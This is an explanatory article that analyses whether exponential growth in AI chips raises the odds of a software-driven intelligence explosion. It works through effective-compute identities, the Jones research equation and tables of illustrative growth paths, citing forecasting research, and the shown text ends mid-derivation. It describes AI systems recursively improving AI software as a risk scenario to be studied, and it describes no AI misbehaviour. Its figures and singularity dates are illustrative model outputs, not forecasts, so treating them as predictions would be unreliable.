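# Does growth in compute make a software-driven intelligence explosion more likely?

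## What the question asks

A software-driven intelligence explosion, or SIE, is a hypothetical episode in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better at improving it, and progress keeps accelerating even though no chips are added. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the neural network's architecture, the training method, the data, and the tools engineers build around a finished model. Researchers assessing whether this could happen usually assume a fixed stock of chips. Some then add that the real stock is growing exponentially, so an explosion must be more likely than their analysis implies. Critics answer that steady growth in chips cannot turn steady progress into accelerating progress. This dispute is partly empirical and partly about what the terms mean.

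The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine far better than any human at all such activities could design better machines still, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last and some other input may run short.

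### Chips, software and their product

Physical compute, H, is the stock of chips, measured in operations per second. Because chips differ, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Software efficiency, A, is how much AI work a unit of physical compute yields. Effective compute, C, is the product of the two, C = A × H.

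Suppose a company owns enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an automated researcher. Its engineers halve the computation each copy needs, so the same chips can now run 2,000 copies. A has doubled and H has not changed. The company then triples its chips and can run 6,000 copies. Effective compute has risen sixfold, a factor of two from software times a factor of three from hardware. Growth rates are easier to handle in log points, the natural logarithm of the growth factor, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If both changes happened within a year, gA was ln 2 (about 0.69), gH was ln 3 (about 1.10), and gC was their sum, ln 6 (about 1.79).

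Cunningham and colleagues measure A as the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. They estimate that A grew 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

Effective compute is a simplification, because better software also lets AI systems do things that they could not do at all before, and that is not obviously the same as having more copies. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count a new capability as a doubling of software if it raises cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this accounting implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research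 than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the output per unit of compute on those tasks. The objection is fair, though most models in this literature keep the single number A, which is far easier to work with.

### Training, experiments and inference

AI research uses compute for several purposes, and authors do not always mean the same one when they write "compute". Training compute is used to train the main model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, largely by training other models that are never released. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including the automated researchers once AI systems do research.

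In Cunningham and colleagues' model, training compute raises capabilities directly, while experiment and inference compute are used to search for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. They found no data on how much inference compute companies use in research.

Eth and Davidson reason mainly about inference. They estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model in early 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Yet much of the historical evidence they use concerns training efficiency, a mismatch they acknowledge. Tadepalli considers only inference compute, and states explicitly that the model therefore cannot show whether a shortage of chips for training or experiments would prevent an explosion.

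Tripling the number of chips can triple the automated workforce in one model and triple the number of experiments in another. How much this difference matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one research input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, so adding to a vast automated workforce helps little if there are too few chips for its experiments.

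### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Growth is super-exponential when the proportional growth rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. It is singular when doubling times shrink so quickly that the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity does that, so a model with a singularity must break down before that date.

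Eth and Davidson have a toy model that produces most of these patterns. The hardware is fixed. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The pace then depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen after that, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes twice as many, every doubling takes two months. If each takes one and a half times as many, the doubling time shrinks by a quarter at every step, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

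| Type of growth | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (a "fizzle") | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 77 | never |
| Exponential | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | never |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | never |
| Singular | 2 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.15 | after 8 months |

The super-exponential path without a singularity does not come from Eth and Davidson. Its doubling times are six months divided by 3, 4, 5 and so on, and their sum is infinite. Its first two doublings are identical to those of the singular path, and the fourth differs by about five days. Observers would therefore learn very little from the start of a real acceleration about which of these paths it was on.

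In the toy model, the outcome depends on r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If the number of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, stays exponential when r is exactly 1, and slows when r is below 1.

In the basic model, which AI researchers borrowed from the growth economics of Charles Jones, r is the ratio λ/β. The level of software, A, improves at a rate dA/dt proportional to R^λ × A^(1−β), where R is research input. The duplication parameter λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research at one time, and it is below 1 when parallel efforts overlap. The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as A rises. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises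 in step with A, so the growth rate of software, (dA/dt)/A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up as software improves if λ exceeds β, which means r is above 1.

### How fast compute is growing

Compute has so far grown roughly exponentially. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. This is 1.6 log points a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

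The figure counts all the operations in a training run, so it can rise without any growth in the stock of chips, when companies train for longer or use more of their existing chips on one model. The total computing capacity of AI chips is a better measure for H. According to Epoch AI, it has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, which is 1.2 log points a year, or a doubling every seven months.

The latest figure, from a headline of 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is lower, with compute capacity growing 2.6× in a year. The two figures are compatible because sales growth has slowed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew at roughly 6× a year in 2023 and has grown at about 2.5× a year since 2024. When sales grow at a constant rate, the accumulated stock eventually grows at the same rate. Hints of further slowing since 2024 are not statistically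 significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The growth rate of compute has therefore been flat or falling, and it would have to keep rising for compute growth to be super-exponential in its own right.

World totals are an imperfect guide to compute growth at a single company. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so the H available to their researchers has grown faster than the global stock. A count of operations is also an incomplete measure, because in the year that compute capacity grew 2.6×, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×.

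### What counts as an explosion

Eth and Davidson define a software-driven intelligence explosion (SIE) as AI progress that keeps accelerating after full automation while hardware stays constant. Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research and development without human labour.

Tadepalli drops the requirement of full automation. In that model, AI systems never take over all human tasks, and the definition holds the number of human researchers fixed along with the stock of chips. An SIE occurs if advances in technology raise the growth rate at a sustained proportional rate, meaning that d ln gA / d ln A stays above some positive number as A grows without limit. This excludes temporary spurts, as well as the path in the table that is super-exponential but not singular, since there each further doubling of A raises the growth rate by a smaller and smaller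 percentage. That fits Tadepalli's remark that defining an SIE as a finite-time singularity would leave the paper's results unchanged.

Cunningham (of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems) and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. They focus on a weaker concept, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress without growth in any outside input, including human labour and training compute. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, progress counts as accelerating right now, even if the acceleration doesn't last. Two of these researchers explain in a note for METR that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for feedback strong enough to cause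 super-exponential growth, and some for fully autonomous growth.

A looser definition requires only that progress be rapid. Forethought, a research organisation that has published much of the work on this subject, describes an SIE in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* as "a period of rapid AI progress due to AI improving AI software". Progress can be rapid without accelerating. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7, the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is a fizzle by their definition, but it still multiplies the capacity of AI software about thirtyfold in under a year.

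### Where compute growth can still matter

Apart from the looser usage, the definitions of an SIE all hold compute constant. Whether an SIE would occur therefore depends on what would happen if the chip stock stood still. The answer is the same for two worlds with identical returns to software research, even if the stock triples every year in one and stands still in the other. By definition, then, compute growth during the episode cannot make an SIE more likely.

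Eth and Davidson's caveat is that hardware will probably keep growing, so "an intelligence explosion may be even more likely" than their discussion implies. This describes a broader event than a software-driven explosion, since the accelerating AI progress could come from any combination of sources. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names some of those combinations. An "AI-technology" explosion needs AI-driven gains in chip design as well as in software, and a "full-stack" explosion also needs AI and robots to build more chips. The disputed case fits neither description and has no agreed name, which doesn't help the debate. In that case, the software feedback falls a little short on its own, and ordinary chip growth, driven by human engineers and investors, supposedly makes up the difference.

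With the stipulation out of the way, three questions about compute remain, and they need not have the same answer.

The question is whether growth in compute can make AI progress accelerate in cases where software feedback alone would not. It allows the chip stock to grow as it does in reality. The answer depends on where compute (H) enters the equation for software research, and so on which use of compute the modeller has in mind.

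One reading of the question is whether growth in compute changes how fast progress goes. Since gC = gA + gH, growth in the chip stock adds at least its own rate to the growth rate of effective compute. People living through a fizzle with a rapidly growing chip stock might find it more dramatic than a slow acceleration without that growth.

The level of compute is a separate question from its growth, since a fixed stock of chips can be large or small. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, starting with twice the chips means two researchers instead of one, which halves the time each doubling takes. In the fizzle scenario, successive doublings then take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 months instead of 2, 3 and 4.5, so progress still fizzles out. Tadepalli's conditions for an SIE likewise don't include the size of the chip stock. But the level may matter indirectly. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software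 approaches its physical limits, and they argue that r is more likely to still be above 1 if full automation arrives sooner. If abundant compute brings automation forward, chip growth in earlier years could raise the odds of an SIE, even under a definition that allows no growth once the episode has begun.

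## The argument that exponential compute growth cannot cause an explosion

Eth and Davidson make the disputed claim twice. In an opening caveat, they say that growing hardware may make an intelligence explosion "even more likely". Near the end of the paper, they write more firmly that "the chances of an intelligence explosion after ASARA should be even higher". ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) is their name for AI that can fully automate AI R&D. They don't explain in either passage how growing hardware would raise the chances.

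Both passages leave out the word "software", so neither is about an SIE, which by definition excludes hardware growth. The broader term, "intelligence explosion", means "a period of very rapid and accelerating AI progress" that ends in significantly superhuman AI. More chips would obviously help make progress very rapid, but the definition also requires acceleration, and the critics' objection is about that requirement.

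Some sources discuss compute growth without claiming that it makes acceleration more likely. Forethought's paper on how quick and big an SIE would be calls a halt in compute growth "obviously a conservative assumption" and expects any further growth to "drive additional progress". Those remarks are about how much progress there would be, and they could be true even if compute growth didn't change the odds of acceleration. The LessWrong essay *the ai explosion might never happen* comes closer to making the claim. It discusses an earlier estimate of roughly 65% for a "software-only singularity" and suggests that the estimate would presumably be somewhat more aggressive if it included AI's contributions to hardware design. But with AI helping to design chips, compute might grow faster than exponentially, whereas the disputed claim is about compute that keeps growing as it does now.

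Nobody knows the returns to software research, r, so the disagreement is about a probability. Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If compute is fixed, this implies about a 60% chance that software progress would accelerate, at least initially, after the first jump in speed from full automation. Eth and Davidson's reasoning implies that the chance should be higher in the real world, where the number of chips is growing, but the critics argue that it should still be 60%.

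### The derivation

The argument starts from the definition of effective compute:

C = A × H

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln C = ln A + ln H

The derivative of ln C with respect to time is (dC/dt)/C, which is the proportional rate at which C grows. Differentiating every term therefore gives the relation between the three growth rates:

gC = gA + gH

An explosion needs accelerating progress, so gC has to rise over time. Differentiating once more shows where a rise could come from:

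dgC/dt = dgA/dt + dgH/dt

Now let the stock of chips grow exponentially, so that H = H₀ × e^(ht), where H₀ is the initial stock and h is a constant. Then ln H is a straight line with slope h. The growth rate gH equals h at every date, and its own rate of change, dgH/dt, is zero. The last equation shrinks to:

dgC/dt = dgA/dt

Physical compute no longer appears in the condition for acceleration, which is that gA must rise. This condition is the same whether the stock of chips is fixed, doubles every year, or increases tenfold.

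An explosion requires gC to keep rising. A rise that stops isn't enough, because software growth could climb from 1.1 to 1.6 log points a year and stay there, which would be ordinary exponential growth at a higher rate. The critics' argument doesn't depend on this distinction, because if steady chip growth cannot raise gC at all, it cannot keep raising it.

### Two companies, four years

Suppose a company triples its software efficiency and quadruples its chips every year.

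| Year | Software efficiency (A) | Physical compute (H) | Effective compute (C) | Growth in C during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12× |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 144 | 12× |
| 3 | 27 | 64 | 1,728 | 12× |
| 4 | 81 | 256 | 20,736 | 12× |

Effective compute grows by the same factor of 12 each year, so its doubling time stays at 3.3 months and its growth does not accelerate in the sense used in this subject. It still ends up more than 20,000 times larger, and the yearly additions rise from 11 to 132 to 1,584 to 19,008, which looks like a runaway process on a graph with a linear scale.

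A second company also quadruples its chips every year, but its software growth speeds up from a threefold gain in the first year to a sixfold gain in the fourth. The last column shows what the doubling times would be with the same software gains but no new chips.

| Year | Growth in A | Growth in H | Growth in C | Doubling time of C (months) | Doubling time with H fixed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
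| 1 | 3× | 4× | 12× | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 4× | 4× | 16× | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5× | 4× | 20× | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 6× | 4× | 24× | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Here progress accelerates in both of the last two columns. The new chips multiply each year's growth by the same factor of four, so they don't contribute to the acceleration. They even make it slightly harder to notice. Over the four years, the doubling time falls by 39% with fixed chips but by only 22% when new chips are added each year, because the constant gH makes up much of the total.

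### Redundant or insufficient

The argument is that exponential growth in the stock of chips is either redundant or insufficient for an explosion. If software efficiency is already growing super-exponentially, effective compute will too, even with a fixed stock of chips. If software efficiency is growing only exponentially, adding exponential chip growth still gives exponential growth in effective compute, because the product of e^(at) and e^(ht) is e^((a+h)t). In a fizzle, where the growth rate of software efficiency (gA) falls towards zero, steady chip growth stops the growth rate of effective compute (gC) from falling below h, so progress continues but does not speed up.

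A rise in the growth rate of chips accelerates progress only while the rate is rising. If a company goes from doubling its stock every year to quadrupling it, gC rises by ln 2, about 0.69 log points, during the switch. Afterwards gH is constant again and so is its contribution. To accelerate progress indefinitely, the stock of chips would have to grow super-exponentially. That could happen in AI-technology and full-stack explosions, which Forethought considers possible even if the software loop is too weak to explode on its own. Both kinds of explosion would need much more than a few more years of present trends in chip purchases.

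By the same algebra, actual compute trends can also count against acceleration. If the drop in Epoch AI's figures for growth in world computing capacity, from 3.3× a year to 2.6×, is a real slowdown, gH has fallen by about 0.24 log points, and gA must rise by the same amount to keep gC constant. A developer whose computing capacity grew in line with the world total, and whose software had been tripling every year, would need a 3.8-fold annual software gain to avoid slowing down.

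The critics can accept that compute growth speeds up progress. Without new chips, the first company's doubling time would be 7.6 months, more than twice as long as in the table. For someone worried about how soon very capable systems arrive, that difference could matter more than whether the curve counts as an explosion.

### The objection from experiments

One natural objection is that more compute helps researchers find better algorithms. They can run more experiments, which improves their chances of finding one. They can also run larger experiments, and some algorithms may prove better only at a large scale, after a heavy initial investment. A company with plenty of compute could also sustain an inefficient self-improvement loop that a company with less compute could not, so such a loop might be easier to start.

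The objection sometimes includes another step, in which the better algorithms help factories make more chips and those chips run more experiments. The critics reasonably reply that this longer version describes a chip-production loop, a different and much slower type of explosion, since fabrication plants and power stations take years to build. People worry about an SIE largely because it could happen as quickly as software can be improved.

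Proponents of this argument also say that a process isn't explosive merely because intelligence helps to produce more intelligence. Many ordinary industries use their own output as an input. Steelworks contain a great deal of steel, for example, but nobody expects steel production to grow explosively as a result. AI companies already use AI to build AI, and if this leads only to exponential growth, it continues the kind of growth the world already has.

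Neither reply answers the short form of the objection, which is that gA depends partly on how many experiments researchers can run, and therefore on H. This objection doesn't rely on factories or on a loose definition of an explosion. The critics might still be right that a steadily growing supply of experiments produces only steady progress, but they would have to show this from an account of how research works, which the equation gC = gA + gH doesn't provide.

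### What the identity leaves open

The relation between the growth rates follows from the definition of effective compute, so it would hold even if chips did all the work of discovery. It does imply that if gC is rising while gH is constant, gA must be rising. The critics also conclude that growth in H did nothing to cause the acceleration, but this requires the further premise that gA would have followed the same path if the stock of chips had not grown.

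The second company's software gains were 3×, 4×, 5× and 6×. Suppose that with a fixed stock of chips, its researchers would have run short of compute for experiments, and the gains would have been 3×, 2.5×, 2.2× and 2×. Chip growth would then have turned a slowdown into an acceleration, even though gH never changed and the derivation still held. The table's last column, which shows progress accelerating on fixed chips, is correct only if the software gains would have been the same without chip growth.

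Some of the literature the critics are answering rejects the premise. Forethought's equations treat compute for experiments and cognitive labour as the two inputs to software research, and hold compute constant. In the earlier analysis quoted in *the ai explosion might never happen*, the alternative to a software singularity is a world where "software progress is reliant on the growth of physical FLOP", or raw computation. Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for constant hardware. This adjustment is a judgement, not based on measurement, but it extends the range below 1, the threshold for acceleration.

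Growing compute might therefore keep software research productive enough to accelerate. This is a possible reason for "even more likely", though neither passage states it. It does not yet show that steady growth in compute would be enough, because that depends on how H enters the equation for gA.

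## What happens when compute is also an input to software research

The equation behind r, the returns to software research, can include the number of chips, but researchers usually hold that number fixed when they solve it. If the number of chips grows, only some of the standard results change.

### The Jones equation

In many growth models of the early 1990s, a larger research workforce made technology improve permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicts this prediction, and proposed a modified model. Applied to AI software, its central equation is:

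dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the gain in software efficiency per unit of time. R is research input, which for Jones meant human researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the general productivity of research. The duplication parameter λ captures what economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only 32%, because 2^0.4 is 1.32. The difficulty parameter β captures "fishing out", the tendency of researchers to find the easiest improvements first. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software:

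gA = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the research team stays the same size, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. If β were zero, the growth rate would not depend on A, and a larger team would make growth permanently faster, the prediction Jones rejected.

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time shows how the growth rate itself changes:

d(ln gA)/dt = λ × gR − β × gA

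When the left-hand side is positive, software's doubling time is shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same relation without assuming that λ and β are constant, so it holds at any moment for the values of λ and β at that moment.

If research input grows at a steady rate, software growth settles where the two terms on the right cancel, at gA = (λ/β) × gR, or r × gR. If r is 0.8 and the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, software eventually improves by 4% a year. If it improved faster than that, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would outweigh the added researchers, and progress would slow. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the same rule for whole economies, where long-run growth equals the growth of research effort multiplied by the strength of increasing returns.

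In Jones's model, steady growth in an outside input therefore sustains progress but doesn't make it accelerate forever. The critics would be right about the long-run effect of chips if chips simply replaced population, but automated research adds a feedback loop that Jones's human researchers did not have.

### Adding the chips

After full automation, research input depends on how many chips there are and how much AI work each one yields:

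R = A × H

This assumes that companies devote a constant share of their chips to research, which can be included in δ. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two reasons for making R proportional to A. If software improvements make AI systems cheaper to run, the same chips can run proportionally more automated researchers. If the improvements make training more efficient, the same chips can train a more capable system. In the second case, R is proportional to A only if the effective number of researchers rises in line with capability, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

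Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. New chips are a second source of the same population growth, so gR = gA + gH. Substituting this into the equation for the change in the growth rate gives:

d(ln gA)/dt = (λ − β) × gA + λ × gH

The first term is the software feedback. Better software enlarges the automated workforce, which speeds up software progress by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up easy improvements, which slows progress by an amount that depends on β. The net effect is positive if r is above 1 and negative if it is below 1. The second term is the contribution of new chips, which is positive as long as the stock of chips keeps growing.

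The critics' derivation has no equivalent of this second term. In the identity gC = gA + gH, a constant gH adds a constant amount to the growth rate of effective compute, but in the research equation it also pushes gA up every year.

Models with fixed compute leave this push out, and some don't show where it would enter. Chan and colleagues write research input as a constant, k, times A. The constant implicitly includes the number of chips, so tripling the chips would triple k. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explicitly includes compute in the equation and then holds it constant because he assumes it will grow much more slowly than self-reinforcing software.

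### Six illustrative paths

The table below compares a fixed stock of chips with a growing one for three values of r. The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. In every row β is 0.5, and λ is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Software initially grows at 2.8 log points a year, doubling every three months, to represent a moment just after full automation has sped up research. That rate is about two and a half times the current pace in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, where algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Where the stock of chips grows, it triples each year (gH = 1.1).

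| r | Chips | gA at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | fixed | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | falls towards zero |
| 0.8 | tripling yearly | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 | levels off at 4.4 |
| 1 | fixed | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | stays at 2.8 |
| 1 | tripling yearly | 2.8 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 14.6 | rises without limit |
| 1.2 | fixed | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 17.5 | infinite after 3.6 years |
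| 1.2 | tripling yearly | 2.8 | 9.0 | – | – | infinite after 1.8 years |

### If r is above 1

With fixed chips, only the feedback term remains, and the growth rate rises at a speed proportional to its own level. Writing g₀ for the initial value of gA, the solution is:

gA(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) × g₀ × t)

The growth rate becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, at t = 1/((λ − β) × g₀). For r = 1.2 in the example, this happens after 1/(0.1 × 2.8), or about 3.6 years.

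With growing chips, the equation becomes simple to solve if one tracks 1/gA instead of gA. The singularity then comes at:

t = ln(1 + λ × gH / ((λ − β) × g₀)) / (λ × gH)

For the same example, this is ln(3.36)/0.66, or 1.8 years. Progress explodes whether or not the number of chips grows, but growth in chips halves the time until the explosion.

Growth in compute shortens the time to the singularity most when r is just above 1. At r = 1.05, again with β = 0.5, it cuts the time from 14.3 years to 3.9. At r = 2, it cuts the time only from about nine months to six. Weak software feedback builds up slowly by itself, and new chips speed up this early stage.

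The r = 1.2 example gives a reason to doubt that Ord's simplification is harmless near the threshold. The software feedback initially raises gA at a proportional rate of 0.28 a year, while the chips contribute 0.66. The chips therefore cause most of the early acceleration, even though the process would explode without them. The software feedback becomes the larger contribution when gA passes 6.6, after about nine months. Software grows faster than the chip stock throughout, as Ord assumes, but its effect on its own growth rate is small because λ and β nearly cancel.

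Chan and colleagues calculate a timeline for a fixed number of chips, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software raises its growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. If the number of chips tripled each year, progress would become ten times faster in about eight months from the same starting pace. This estimate may exaggerate the benefit of new chips, because their effect is proportional to λ, which Ord and Tadepalli both cap at 1.

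The singularity dates are useful mainly for comparing fixed and growing chips under the same assumptions, not as predictions. Eighteen months into the example with r = 1.2 and growing chips, software would double every nine or ten days, but Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can now take three months or more. Ord proves that there can be no singularity if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however much each round achieves. Growth could still be super-exponential for a while.

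### If r is exactly 1

When λ equals β, the software feedback cancels out. With fixed chips gA never changes, so software grows exponentially. With growing chips, the equation reduces to:

d(ln gA)/dt = λ × gH

The growth rate of software efficiency now grows exponentially, so software efficiency itself grows double-exponentially. In the example, its doubling time falls from three months to about 17 days over three years.

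When r is 1, software grows exponentially if the number of chips is fixed. If the number of chips grows exponentially instead, effective compute grows super-exponentially, because more chips mean more automated researchers, who keep raising software's growth rate. This is a strict counterexample to the critics' argument. The product of two exponentials is an exponential, as the critics say, but they wrongly assume that software would stay on its old exponential path as the number of chips grew.

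In this case, software growth keeps accelerating, but software doesn't reach infinity at any finite date, as in the super-exponential path without a singularity described earlier. Each doubling of software adds the same amount to gA, about 0.38 log points a year in the example. Ord studies this kind of growth in the equation dA/dt = A × log(A), and considers it plausible when A and log(A) have different sources. His example is a research workforce whose members each become slightly more productive as the workforce grows. A steadily growing stock of chips would also produce this kind of growth.

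The counterexample disproves the critics' general claim, but it doesn't by itself make endless acceleration more likely. Economists call r = 1 a "knife-edge" because the slightest change in r leads to different long-run behaviour. Any continuous probability distribution over r gives the exact value 1 a probability of zero.

When r is just below 1, however, the long-run behaviour can be a poor guide to the first few years, because software progress can accelerate rapidly before it levels off. At r = 0.95, with the other numbers unchanged, gA would fall from 2.8 to 2.3 over three years if the stock of chips stayed fixed, but would rise to 8.9 if the stock tripled each year. In the second case, gA would eventually level off near 21, with software doubling every 12 days.

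### If r is below 1

Here the software feedback is negative, and its drag becomes stronger as gA rises. The push from new chips stays constant. The two balance when gA reaches:

gA = λ × gH / (β − λ) = r/(1 − r) × gH

A single doubling of the chip stock illustrates this formula. It doubles research input, which eventually yields r doublings of software. Those software gains enlarge the automated workforce, which yields another r² doublings, then r³, and so on. If r is 0.8, the series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + ... adds up to 4, so each doubling of chips eventually leads to four doublings of software. If r were 1 or more, the terms would not shrink and the series would have no finite sum, so software growth could not settle at a steady rate.

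The multiplier rises steeply as r approaches 1:

| r | Doublings of software per doubling of chips | Long-run gA if chips triple yearly | Software doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20.9 | 0.4 |

In the example with r = 0.8, if the stock of chips is fixed, gA falls from 2.8 to 1.5 over three years and the doubling time lengthens from three months to five and a half. If the stock triples each year, gA rises to 3.8 and the doubling time shortens to just over two months. Software efficiency improves about 24,000-fold over that period, compared with about 450-fold on fixed chips. The critics would classify both paths as "no explosion", and they would be right in the long run, because gA cannot rise above 4.4.

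The growth rate approaches this ceiling gradually, following a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that biologists use to model a population nearing the limit of its food supply. In the example, gA reaches 4.1 after five years and 4.37 after ten. It never stops rising, but nearly all of the acceleration happens in the first few years.

The ceiling is proportional to the growth rate of the chip stock, so any slowdown in chip growth lowers it by a multiple of that slowdown. Epoch AI's two recent figures for the growth of world computing capacity, 3.3× and 2.6× a year, differ by 0.24 log points. At r = 0.8, long-run gA is 4.8 with the higher figure and 3.8 with the lower one, a difference of almost one log point.

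If chip growth stopped, software progress would stop accelerating at once unless r were above 1. Suppose that r = 0.8 and that, after three years of tripling, the company can buy no more chips. The growth rate of software, by then 3.8, would fall to 2.8 within a year and to 1.8 within three. At r = 1, it would stay at the 14.6 it had reached. At r = 1.2, even if purchases stopped after only one year, the singularity would still arrive about 13 months later. Below r = 1, software progress can accelerate only while the company keeps buying chips, which is why Cunningham and colleagues hold outside inputs fixed when they define self-sustaining acceleration.

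### What the equation assumes about research

The results depend on R = A × H, which may understate or overstate how much chips contribute to research. A company with three times as many chips could run three times as many automated researchers, but it could also train a more capable model to do the research, so tripling H might more than triple R. Alternatively, research input might grow less than proportionally with chips. The formula R = A^a × H^b allows for both possibilities, where a and b measure how strongly research input responds to software and to chips. The condition for an explosion then becomes λ × a > β. Because b isn't in this condition, a larger contribution from chips makes progress faster and raises any ceiling but doesn't change the threshold.

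The H in the equation is the number of chips that run automated researchers, not the total stock, so companies can also increase it by reassigning chips they already own. According to an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Tripling the whole stock every year would take about four years to produce the same increase. Because the share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at no more than 1%, and it can't keep growing this fast for long. Reassigning chips could therefore speed up software research for a while even when the total stock is growing slowly, but it cannot supply the steady growth that the long-run formula requires.

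Full automation is a stronger assumption. As long as people do some of the work, chips are only part of the research input. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research effort as a spending-weighted average of growth in human labour, experiment compute and inference compute. If inference were half of spending, growth of 1.1 log points a year in inference chips would add only 0.55 log points a year to the growth of research effort.

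The remaining human tasks could even make additional chips almost useless. In Tadepalli's model, where AI never takes over every research task, the human tasks limit what any amount of automated work can achieve. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, then at Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61, research capacity could never exceed about 370 times what the human researchers would produce alone. This limit rises only when AI learns to do more of the tasks, however many chips are added. If AI learns them too slowly, no rate of chip growth can produce a lasting acceleration.

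The conditions for an explosion would change if experiments needed their own chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that if chips and research labour are poor substitutes, an explosion with a fixed stock of chips requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. The Jones equation with R = A × H also takes chip growth as given. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead lets AI raise economic output, which then pays for more research.

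Even if its assumptions hold, the equation is being applied far outside the range in which it has been tested. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models against growth rates of a few per cent a year. In the example, software efficiency starts out growing 16-fold a year. Physical limits on software also mean that r cannot stay above 1 forever. The example with r = 0.8 is therefore relevant even if r starts well above 1, because r would probably pass through such values before a real explosion ended.

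### When growing chips turn a slowdown into an acceleration

When r is below 1, a growing supply of chips doesn't always make software progress accelerate. If software starts out growing faster than its long-run rate, its growth slows towards that rate. In the example with r = 0.5, gA would fall continuously from 2.8 towards 1.1. The new chips would keep it from falling towards zero.

Rearranging the research equation gives the exact condition for gA to be rising at a particular moment:

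r > gA / (gA + gH)

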